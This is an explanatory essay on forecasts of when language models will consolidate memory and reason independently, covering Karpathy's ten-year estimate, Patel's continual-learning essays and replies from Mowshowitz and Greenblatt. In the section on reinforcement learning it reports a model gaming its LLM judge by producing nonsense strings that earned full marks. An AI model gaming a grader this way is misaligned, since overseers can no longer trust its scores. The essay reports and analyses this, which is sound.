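# Estimates of when language models will consolidate memory and reason independently

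## What language models lack, and how anyone puts a date on it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out a task over many steps. These systems write software and answer questions in most academic subjects, but they do not turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge as people do, and researchers dispute how far they can reason without human direction. Estimates of when this will change range from one year to twenty, and some people think the memory gap is already closing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that it would take about a decade to work through such gaps.

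### One fact, two sessions

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the others. The weights start out random. During training, a developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of that text. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so users' messages don't change them.

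Suppose an engineer tells a model that her team has moved its test server to a machine called Heron. The software splits her sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds them to the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. For each token, the network computes numbers called keys and values and stores them in a key-value cache. When she asks an hour later for a script that runs the tests, the network uses the cached numbers to write one that points to Heron. She corrects its layout, and the next scripts follow her correction. Researchers call this improvement within a session in-context learning. It relies on what is in the context window and does not change the model's weights.

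Nobody knows exactly how in-context learning works. Karpathy described to Patel an experiment in which researchers gave a model the x and y values of points on a line, then a new x, and the model supplied the matching y. In effect, it performed linear regression. The researchers found something resembling gradient descent inside the model. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, so the model may well be running a small learning procedure on temporary values instead of its weights.

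In the afternoon the engineer opens a new session. The cache is empty and the weights haven't changed since the morning, so the model has no information about Heron. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a more familiar example, in which someone who has written a paper with a model's help must paste it back in before starting on the follow-up.

Products use stored-text memory to reduce the problem. The system saves notes, files or past transcripts and reads them back into the context window. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note reading "test server: Heron" would spare the engineer from repeating herself, but the model's weights would stay the same. In October 2026, Google Research's post *The sleep framework* still described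 deployed models as "largely static" and proposed an experimental way to change that.

### Bits per token

Patel put a number on the difference between what a model retains from training and what it holds during a session. His example was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model from Meta (a parameter here is a weight). Its training text came to about 15 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). If each weight takes up 16 bits, the sum for the weights is:

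70 billion weights × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits

1.12 trillion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

For the cache, the necessary figures are in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The network has 80 layers. In each layer it stores a key and a value for every token, in 8 separate "heads", and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token

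163,840 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

That is about 2.6 million bits, and dividing by the unrounded figure for the weights gives a ratio of roughly 35 million. Karpathy broadly agreed with the comparison. He calls what is in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and likens the context window to working memory. A model asked about a book is often roughly right, but its answers get much better when the relevant chapter is pasted into the context window.

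The ratio is easy to over-read because it compares storage space rather than information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token can carry at most 17 bits (2 to the 17th power is 131,072). The rest of those 2.6 million bits hold intermediate results that the network could recompute from the same text and weights. Comparing 17 bits with 0.07 lowers the ratio from 35 million to around 230.

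The ratio also depends on engineering choices. Meta gave the model 8 key-value heads for its 64 attention heads to save memory. With 64 key-value heads, the cache and the ratio would be eight times larger for the same text. The 0.07 is also an average over a very repetitive body of text, in which some facts appear thousands of times and others once. These objections don't undermine Karpathy's qualitative point that a model has direct access to the text in its session but keeps only a compressed residue of its training text. However, the ratio doesn't show how hard it would be to move something from the cache into the weights.

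### Why developers do not simply train on the day's conversations

Training the model on the morning's session is the obvious way to solve the engineer's problem, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights are trained on something new. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, McCloskey and Cohen identified this problem in 1989. A network stores its knowledge of different tasks in overlapping weights, and training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce the new errors without protecting the old task. Making the weights harder to change would reduce forgetting but also limit new learning, a trade-off that researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

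The severity of catastrophic forgetting in today's large models is disputed. Transformer maintains that it is as inevitable in them as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a good argument against this. Developers train a language model in stages on very different material, first general text, then example answers, then tasks with rewards. If each stage wiped out the one before, the products would not work. The essay also cites findings that larger networks forget less, and that "lost" knowledge often survives in the inner layers and can be recovered by retraining the output layers.

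That seems right but incomplete. Engineers plan those stages, choose the data and test the result, and no one does this for a stream of remarks from one user. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* adds that even a little extra training can damage abilities that nobody thought to test.

Brains face the same dilemma, and the leading account of how they handle it is the theory of complementary learning systems. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, have trouble forming new memories and retrieving recent ones. The hippocampus learns fast, but *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* explains that fast learning also causes new memories to soon overwrite older ones. A brain with only this store would suffer catastrophic forgetting. So the hippocampus holds a new memory briefly and gradually trains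 the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns slowly and keeps what it learns.

Memory consolidation turns recent experience into lasting knowledge. *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* describes the standard model, in which the brain repeatedly reactivates a memory over days and weeks until the neocortex can retrieve it without the hippocampus. Much of this seems to happen during sleep. Neuroscientists have recorded the hippocampus of sleeping rats replaying earlier patterns of activity. Replay also mixes new memories with other experience, so the neocortex doesn't have to train on one new thing alone.

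The theory is a simplification. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* reports that later research has complicated the standard model, and that consolidation extends well beyond interaction between the hippocampus and cortex. *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* allows for some of the transfer to happen while a person is awake and recalling things.

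The comparison is still useful for language models, which have a fast store, the context window, and a slow one, the weights. Deployed models have no regular process for moving information from the context window into the weights. Karpathy told Patel that he builds up something like a context window during the day, that sleep distils it into the weights of his brain, and that language models have no equivalent. He is wary of such analogies and doubts that anyone should copy the brain part by part. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) is one research attempt to add a consolidation step.

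Consolidation is one route to continual learning, the broader ability to gain lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. Continual learning also includes using what is learned in one task to do better at others. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the greatest weakness of current models is how little the many tasks they have already learned help them with an entirely new field.

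Some researchers use "continual learning" more loosely. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper, includes in-context learning and memory features as well as weight changes after release. By that definition, the engineer's model was already a continual learner before lunch. Much of the disagreement over dates comes from people defining the term differently.

### Reasoning without direction

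Independent reasoning covers solving problems unlike those in the training data, checking one's own steps, and working at length without human direction. In October 2025, Karpathy judged that models fell short on all three. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small ChatGPT clone, and the coding models repeatedly suggested a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. He said they had too much memory of how people usually do it.

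Karpathy's complaint about self-checking concerned reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for reaching right answers. The model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, and training strengthens every step of the successful ones, including the wrong turns. A person who had solved the problem would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well, and Karpathy saw nothing in language models that did this. Patel had pointed out earlier in the conversation that models catch their own mistakes and back up during a session. Both observations can be true, because a correction made in the context window lasts only as long as that context does.

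Karpathy judged models on long tasks by comparing them with an employee or intern one would hire. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a paper by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists similar shortcomings as of September 2025: models were not reliable or adaptable enough and had few original insights. Both descriptions are a year old, which is a long time in this field.

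The two gaps overlap, because an agent that works alone for a month has to use on day thirty what it learned on day two. Still, an AI system can do remarkable things without continual learning. For example, a model may reach a new result in an area of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that area more efficiently.

### Whether the gap is "architectural"

People often call these shortcomings architectural, meaning that they come from the network's design, including its layers, its connections and the split between fixed weights and a temporary cache. If so, the remedy is a different network. But it might also lie in training or in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs it through a task. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a model rewarded for success across many sessions might learn to write itself notes or adjust its own weights, much as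 in-context learning emerged from ordinary training without anyone designing it. Karpathy was not persuaded, because a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same place.

Progress so far gives some support to those who doubt that a new architecture is necessary. Meta's researchers described Llama 3 as a standard design and credited its gains mainly to better data and larger-scale training. Heitmann and colleagues likewise attribute much of the recent progress they list to more computing power. Neither observation settles whether memory requires a new architecture, because scaling up a model with fixed weights, even for years, leaves its weights fixed.

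*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether continual learning needs a new idea. A combination of notes, retrieval and occasional retraining may be enough, in which case the obstacles are practical, such as the expense of updating weights often or separately for each user. Or models may have to lose the hard boundary between the present session and everything before it, since brains have none. The answer matters a great deal for dates, because engineering work can be roughly scheduled from past experience, whereas a missing idea may arrive next month or in fifteen years.

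### What a dated estimate has to contain

To be checkable later, an estimate must state an event, a threshold for deciding that it has happened, a probability, and the conditions on which the estimate depends. Karpathy's estimate of a decade had no probability. A small prediction market came closer with the question *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* Its rules require a conceptual advance that applies to general language models. Better results from scaling alone do not count, and a paper claiming a good result is not enough. At one point the market price implied a 39 percent chance, which is weak evidence. The question is also about better learning from context, so the market could resolve to "yes" while users still had to repeat what they told a model in an earlier conversation.

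The conditions a forecast assumes can move its date by years. Two forecasters may agree on how hard memory is but give different dates because only one expects AI systems to take over much of the research.

Many forecasters give a median date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Readers can easily mistake this for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives an older example, about the much larger event of transformative AI. It took figures from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, and ran them through a model built by the research group Epoch. The median was 2065, but the same calculation gave a 38 percent chance by 2050 and only 66 percent by 2100, leaving about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The method used to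 reach a date can matter more than beliefs about the technology. When a survey asked superforecasters directly for the probability by 2070, they gave 3.75 percent, compared with 53 percent from the model.

Few forecasts address continual learning specifically. Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers for *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, and got ten replies, one of which they agreed not to publish. The respondents they name are two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, a staff member and a research fellow at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and an employee of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that updates persistently during use, learns new capabilities efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget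 old ones.

Seven people answered the question about timing. Five of them gave less than a 50 percent chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30 percent. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Because the respondents were so few and were chosen by no particular method, their answers are weak evidence of what the field thinks.

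The spread of answers is more informative, though it partly reflects different readings of the question. Two respondents thought the definition required changes to the weights, which would rule out a model that writes skills for itself, and another found it too loose to forecast. One person expected it to take 10 to 15 years. Another, who had answered 40 percent, would have answered about 65 percent if the question had asked about working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security, rather than agents in widespread use.

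## Andrej Karpathy's estimate of about a decade

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called 2025 "the year of AI agents", as Roytburg reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025). Karpathy thought the industry was over-predicting, and he responded to the slogan by saying it would be the decade of agents. In October 2025, Patel asked him what would take that long.

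Karpathy answered that the time would go into making agents work. He meant agents you would hire like an employee or an intern, and he asked why Patel didn't already give his staff's work to Claude or Codex, the agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, and couldn't operate a computer properly. They also had no continual learning, so you couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about a decade to work through all of those issues.

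Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years, and asked why Karpathy had settled on ten. Karpathy said it was intuition. He had spent about 15 years in the field and had watched people make predictions and seen how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

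### What the ten years refer to

The episode's title refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karpathy still uses OpenAI's early definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better, and he regards leaving out physical work as a major concession. But he gave the ten-year figure in answer to a question about agents and offered no separate date for AGI. Two Fortune reporters interpreted the figure differently within a day of each other. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, took it to be the wait for agents that work, while Roytburg took it to be the minimum wait for AGI.

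Karpathy had posted a clarification on X soon after the interview, before either article appeared. He wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", which suggests that he was content with the title. He also called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" compared with the views at an AI house party in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with those of the growing number of AI sceptics. That would mean the party guests expected AGI in one or two years. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that those parties must be crazy, since the people he followed mostly expected it in four to ten years.

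These views are easiest to reconcile if Karpathy's hireable agent is very close to AGI for office work. Mowshowitz suggested this too, since he thought a decade was an eternity to wait for useful agents but a less strange estimate for full AGI. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the same difference in definitions on his weblog. He wrote that agents that learn on the job and replace a person were clearly not coming in 2025, but that coding agents good at running tools in a loop had already arrived.

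Karpathy's estimate is for a whole list of improvements, not memory consolidation alone, so it depends on when the slowest one arrives. If continual learning arrived in 2028 but reliable computer use took until 2035, his estimate could still be right.

### Memory: the missing overnight step

In Karpathy's comparison with sleep, a model would have to go back over the day's events, analyse them at length, generate practice material from them and train on it. The changes might go into a separate set of weights for each user, perhaps a LoRA, a small add-on that developers can train without changing the rest of the network. For the engineer with the test server, this process might turn her one remark about Heron into a few dozen questions and answers, then use them to train her add-on overnight.

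He also compared language models with the brain part by part. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reminded him of cortical tissue because it can learn patterns in almost any kind of data. He found a model's written-out reasoning a bit like the work of the prefrontal cortex and reinforcement learning a bit like that of the basal ganglia, but he saw no obvious counterpart for the hippocampus. Mowshowitz objected that he wanted to know which capabilities were missing, not which brain parts, which seems fair here. The context window already does roughly the hippocampus's job except for the transfer of memories during sleep, so the missing hippocampus and the missing sleep should count as one complaint.

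A more technical obstacle is that the practice material models write for themselves has too little variety. Karpathy said that people absorb a book by treating it as a set of prompts for their own thoughts and for arguments with friends. Training a model on its own reflections is harder because if you ask it ten times to think about the same chapter, each answer seems reasonable but all ten are nearly the same. Similarly, he said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse, which researchers call collapse.

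Karpathy first told Patel that there might be no fundamental solution, but about five minutes later he said he didn't know whether the problem was all that fundamental. Developers could reward a model for more varied answers, but it might then drift into very rare words or a language of its own. He also said that most of the work people want from models doesn't require variety, so the companies have had little reason to pursue it. If that is the main cause, the problem may be easier to solve once somebody needs it solved, which would be a reason to expect less than a decade.

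### Reasoning: bad grading and too much memory

Karpathy described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single right-or-wrong signal at the end. If the attempt succeeds, training strengthens every step in it, including the wrong turns. Grading each step would provide more feedback, but partial solutions have no answer key, so developers use another language model as a judge, and training then reinforces answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. In one case he described, a model's scores on maths problems suddenly became perfect. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that the judge gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there is always another that will fool it. Karpathy thought this kind of grading might work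 for 10 or 20 training steps but would fail over 100 or 1,000.

Karpathy also complained that models remember too much. After one or two passes over a random string of characters, a model can recite it, which no person could do. He thinks people benefit from their poor memories, which force them to look for general patterns. He would like to strip a model down to a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts. Such a core might need only about a billion weights, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of 2025.

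Mowshowitz predicts that this will turn out wrong. He argues that knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence, and that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb. The best answer came from a reader in the comments, who took Karpathy's point to be about how models train. Reinforcement learning takes the shortest route to a right answer, so a model that can recall the answer from its training data doesn't need to learn how to work it out. This argument is persuasive for familiar problems but weaker for freshly written ones, where there is nothing to recall. In either case, it doesn't follow that the best model is a tiny one.

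Coding agents' uneven performance on nanochat, Karpathy's small ChatGPT clone, fits the same explanation. The agents did well on the routine parts. They also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, because he had a working Python version and tests to check the result against. They did badly on the parts he had arranged in his own way. Patel observed that this counts against expecting AI to speed up AI research soon, since research consists largely of code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were a bit longer. His estimate of a decade therefore assumes that models will not take over much of the research in the meantime.

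### Earlier attempts and the march of nines

Karpathy's remaining reasons come from the history of AI research. Around 2013 many researchers turned to reinforcement learning on Atari video games, and OpenAI followed in its early years. Karpathy considers this a misstep. His own project at OpenAI, part of a programme called Universe, was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents do better because developers build them on a language model that can already interpret the page. Karpathy said that researchers had tried to build complete agents too early several times, and that some part of the foundation may still be missing.

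He also described an experiment from a few years earlier, in which he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then updated it with 33 years of better algorithms. That halved the error. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much training data and longer training. Karpathy concluded that progress needs everything to improve together, with no single factor dominating. He expects the same to hold for the next ten years, and guesses that in 2035 developers will still be training giant neural networks by gradient descent.

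Karpathy linked his timelines most directly to his experience at Tesla, where he led the self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He describes progress there as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. In about 2014 he had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was nearly finished. By his own rough count, the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, and he said in 2025 that self-driving was still not done.

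Long tasks show why the later nines matter. Suppose that an agent must complete 100 steps, that a mistake at any step ruins the job, and that mistakes occur independently. Its chance of success is then its reliability per step multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
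| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 steps |

So an agent that does very well on each step can still fail most day-long tasks. Real agents do somewhat better than the table suggests because they catch some of their own mistakes.

But the last column also makes the march of nines look less gloomy, because each nine makes the task an agent can manage ten times longer. If agents gained nines per step at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, the length of task they could handle would grow between 100-fold and 1,000-fold in five years, doubling every six to nine months. So the time an agent can be left alone could grow quickly even if each nine takes equal work and near-perfection is slow to arrive. The argument also doesn't help much in predicting memory consolidation, because nines measure the reliability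 of an ability that already works most of the time, and in October 2025 deployed models couldn't consolidate memory at all.

Patel doubted the comparison for another reason. He said much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they supply, since they still make plenty of mistakes. He also thought self-driving was slow because failures can do great harm, and that the same is true of serious software, where a single error can expose millions of people's personal data. He granted that software spreads much faster than anything physical.

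### Which of these reasons point to ten years

Most of these reasons only identify something that models lack. If models have no overnight step, no trustworthy way of grading partial work and too little variety in their reflections, it is reasonable to doubt they will match a good employee next year. But the same gaps are also consistent with an estimate of four years or thirty. Similarly, the failure of Universe is evidence that some steps have to come before others, but it doesn't show how far along the sequence we are now.

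Karpathy said in the interview that learning to turn raw models into assistants by having them imitate human conversation took two to three years of work. He then said "we need three or four or five more" major changes to how language models learn. At two to three years each, these would take six to fifteen years if they came one after another, though companies can work on several at once. Karpathy didn't do this calculation himself, and the inputs are very loose, but it is the closest thing in the interview to a derivation of his estimate of a decade.

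Karpathy also said that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in his 15 years in AI, and that they came with surprising regularity. At that rate, a decade would bring one or two more. His estimate of a decade would be about right if memory needs one big new idea and then some years of engineering, but too long if notes and occasional retraining are enough.

Both calculations assume that progress will continue at its past pace, and Mowshowitz disagrees most strongly with this assumption. He argues that investment has grown enormously and AI is already speeding up AI research, so it would be odd for 2025 to 2035 to look like 2015 to 2025. He also rejects the lesson of the LeCun experiment, because a company can make up for one weak factor by spending more on the others, even if improving everything at once is more efficient. The experiment is also a poor guide to the pace of progress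 because many later algorithms were designed for large amounts of data and show little of their value on a 1989 problem.

Karpathy's best reply is that compilers, search engines and code editors have been making programmers faster for decades, and each generation of tools helped to build the next. The historical pace of progress already includes that speed-up. Progress will get faster only if AI helps researchers more than those earlier tools did, and as of October 2025 AI agents had been of little use to him on nanochat. This is a good answer, but it depends on how useful the agents were then.

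They also disagree about how special continual learning is. Mowshowitz suspects that people make too much of it, and cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the view that in theory you can put everything in the context window. Mowshowitz thinks the more important difference is that people learn from far fewer examples. Another of his readers replied that an agent recording one screenshot per second would fill a window of 100 million tokens within minutes. That is a large exaggeration, since the window would last about 28 hours at 1,000 tokens per screenshot. But that is still less than four working days, whereas employees stay for years.

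The same reader also makes a better argument. Someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* dies at the first enemy, remembers to jump the next time, and by the third attempt jumps without thinking. The player can then build on that habit when the obstacles get harder. A model that keeps the lesson in its context window is more like an amnesiac who has to look in a book before every move. The objection is weaker if models can use their context quickly and well enough, which experiments would have to test.

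Mowshowitz also addressed Karpathy's 15 years of watching reputable people predict too much too soon. He conceded that many specific predictions failed, but said that AI as a whole has advanced much further since about 2018 than most people expected. A forecaster who remembers mainly the failed predictions will guess too late a date.

### What Karpathy has said and done since

Karpathy's way of programming changed sharply within about two months of the interview. In October he preferred to type the first few letters of a line and let a model complete it. The Decoder reports in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* that in November he still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions were reversed. He called it the biggest change to his working habits in about two decades of programming, and judged that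 Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. On 26 December, according to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026), he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

By February 2026 Karpathy was saying that agents had barely worked before December but now did. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he gave the example of a dashboard for analysing video. An agent built it in 30 minutes from his plain English description, solving problems along the way. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported in March that Karpathy had stopped writing code himself.

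Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents, but less so about what he had said would take a decade. In January he still warned people to watch the models closely on any code that mattered. He wrote that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, rarely asked for clarification, and produced 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In February he added that they needed human direction, judgement and taste. An intern with those faults would need a lot of supervision, and none of the improvements he described involved a model remembering the previous week's work. Part of the contrast may also come from differences between the projects, since nanochat was an unusually hard test, as Mowshowitz had noted.

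Even so, the episode weakens the estimate. Karpathy had said he based the ten years on his sense of how quickly the field moves, and in the kind of work he knows best, it then moved much faster than he had implied.

Karpathy still held other parts of his October diagnosis the following April. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) lists him among those present at the investment firm's event on 20 April. In his talk there, which Dubach describes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he complained that a leading model could reorganise 100,000 lines of code and yet advise him to walk to a car wash, where he would need the car. Much as he had said of nanochat, he explained that models excel at whatever the companies included in reinforcement learning and struggle outside it. In July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence of acceleration and likewise found it impressive but less decisive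 than it first appears, because models still have trouble with complicated real-world tasks.

Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026 to work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, said Karpathy would build a team to speed up that research with Claude, as Buntz reports in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*. In his announcement, which Geo News quotes in *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*, Karpathy said he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative". The move doesn't show that he has changed his estimate. But in October 2025 he gave the models' weakness at new research code as a reason for longer timelines, and he now leads an effort to use a model for that kind of research. If the effort succeeds, that reason will no longer hold. He also now has a commercial interest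 in the timeline, which he didn't have then.

Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* describes a post from October 2026 in which he went further, saying that advanced agents can finish work in weeks that would have taken some of the most experienced professionals years. He estimated that about 5,000 people had access to such systems, and said that a small group of professionals were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He now worried about the people who must check the results, because thousands of agents produce more than anyone can read.

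That is well beyond an intern nobody would hire, at least for programming and mathematics. It does not show progress on memory, since a large group of agents can finish an enormous project without any of them keeping what it learned. Karpathy has made no widely reported statement since October 2025 that repeats, shortens or withdraws the ten-year estimate, so it reflects his view before the agents of December 2025.

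## The view that a new way of learning has to be found first

Karpathy named several things that agents lacked and expected ordinary research and engineering to supply them. Others think the date depends on one of these, learning. They argue that current training produces systems that learn much less well than people do, and that more of the same training won't make them learn like people. Some of them expect to add one missing piece to today's models, while others want a machine that learns differently from the start.

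### A score of zero

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from October 2025, makes one of the milder predictions, that long-term memory will need a breakthrough but not a new paradigm, so most of today's methods could stay. It uses a definition of AGI that divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory storage, each worth up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, both score zero on long-term memory storage.

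The weights of both models stay fixed in use, so a test of what they keep from one session to the next could hardly find anything. The score of zero confirms that the ability is missing but doesn't measure how hard it would be to add. It also gives forecasters no trend to extend, as a rise from 2 to 4 would. Giving each ability an equal share of the total can also mislead, because a model with full marks on everything else would score 90 and look nearly finished, even if the last 10 points took longer than the other 90.

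### Patel's saxophone students

Patel argued that continual learning was a much bigger obstacle. He made the case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay published on his Dwarkesh Podcast website four months before he interviewed Karpathy. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for producing the show. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post online and write essays with him passage by passage. These short tasks, with text in and text out, ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

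They also stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his style over a few paragraphs, but it lost it all when the session ended.

Patel compared writing better prompts with an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel doubts that any notes could be good enough. For the same reason, he distrusts products that compress a long session into a summary. Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

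Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He then gave the years he would bet on at even odds. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do a week of office work, such as completing a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He chose 2032, four years later, for an AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does while working. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor would.

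The reasoning behind 2032 is thin, and Patel called his probability distributions "super wide". He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so he thought it plausible that another seven years would be enough.

Over the previous decade, the computing power that developers used to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 1,000, and ten more years by about a million. Patel argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that anyone can spend on training rule out a millionfold increase. In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a podcast interview, he expected the energy for further growth to run out by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. After that, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already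 have found the easy ones.

He therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. If learning on the job is also most likely to arrive while computing power is still growing quickly, much of the 50 percent chance he gave it lies before 2030, and the other 50 percent is spread thinly over the decades after 2032. He said the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

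### Is the difference one of kind?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he agreed with much of the essay and also had a median of roughly 2032 for "things going crazy". But he rejected the claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble the way people learn. He guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A developer could train a model on the same two kinds of feedback.

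Greenblatt thought this would currently work worse for models than for people for two reasons. Models are worse at checking their own work, especially once training starts to reward whatever passes the check. They also learn little from each example (poor sample efficiency). He called both differences quantitative and said models were improving on both. For the podcast jobs, he thought simple fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy-to-use feature.

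Greenblatt is probably right that there is no sharp line. But a difference of degree can be enormous, and Karpathy saw a judge model give full marks to wrong answers, which shows how badly the checking can fail. Greenblatt's reply is a stronger argument against calling the problem fundamental than for expecting a quick solution.

Greenblatt also questioned whether human-like learning has to come first. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many, to train one model. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with no more computing than a brain uses, would immediately be far beyond any human. He therefore expected efficient learning either to arrive late or to need much more computing per example. He thought AI would probably automate AI research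 before it matched the best people at learning on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also expected automation to help, and put flexible learning on the job at the end of 2028.

Mowshowitz found Patel's saxophone analogy less convincing. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he pointed out that someone teaching a language model can start again with the same model in the same state as many times as necessary. The notes given to the model can also run to hundreds of thousands of words and include programs for it to use. If four paragraphs of Patel's editing teach a model his style, Patel could save a collection of such edits and load it every time. If a model keeps undoing an optimisation, he could add a code comment explaining the optimisation, as human programmers do.

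These remedies work better for Patel's transcripts than for a job whose skills nobody can write down. Experiments can show how much notes and long contexts help, so the analogy shouldn't settle the question either way. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that both of Patel's dates were too late.

The same post quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who said this looked like the sort of limitation that holds until someone discovers a "magic trick". He gave the example of reinforcement learning applied to a model's written-out reasoning. On this view, something new is necessary, but the lack of a solution in 2025 was weak evidence about whether one would exist in 2027.

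### Skills trained in one by one

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a different kind of evidence from how AI companies spend their money. An industry had grown up to build training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and receives a score. One environment might teach it to navigate a web browser and another to build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that a new employee doesn't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use, so this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and AGI is not close if they won't.

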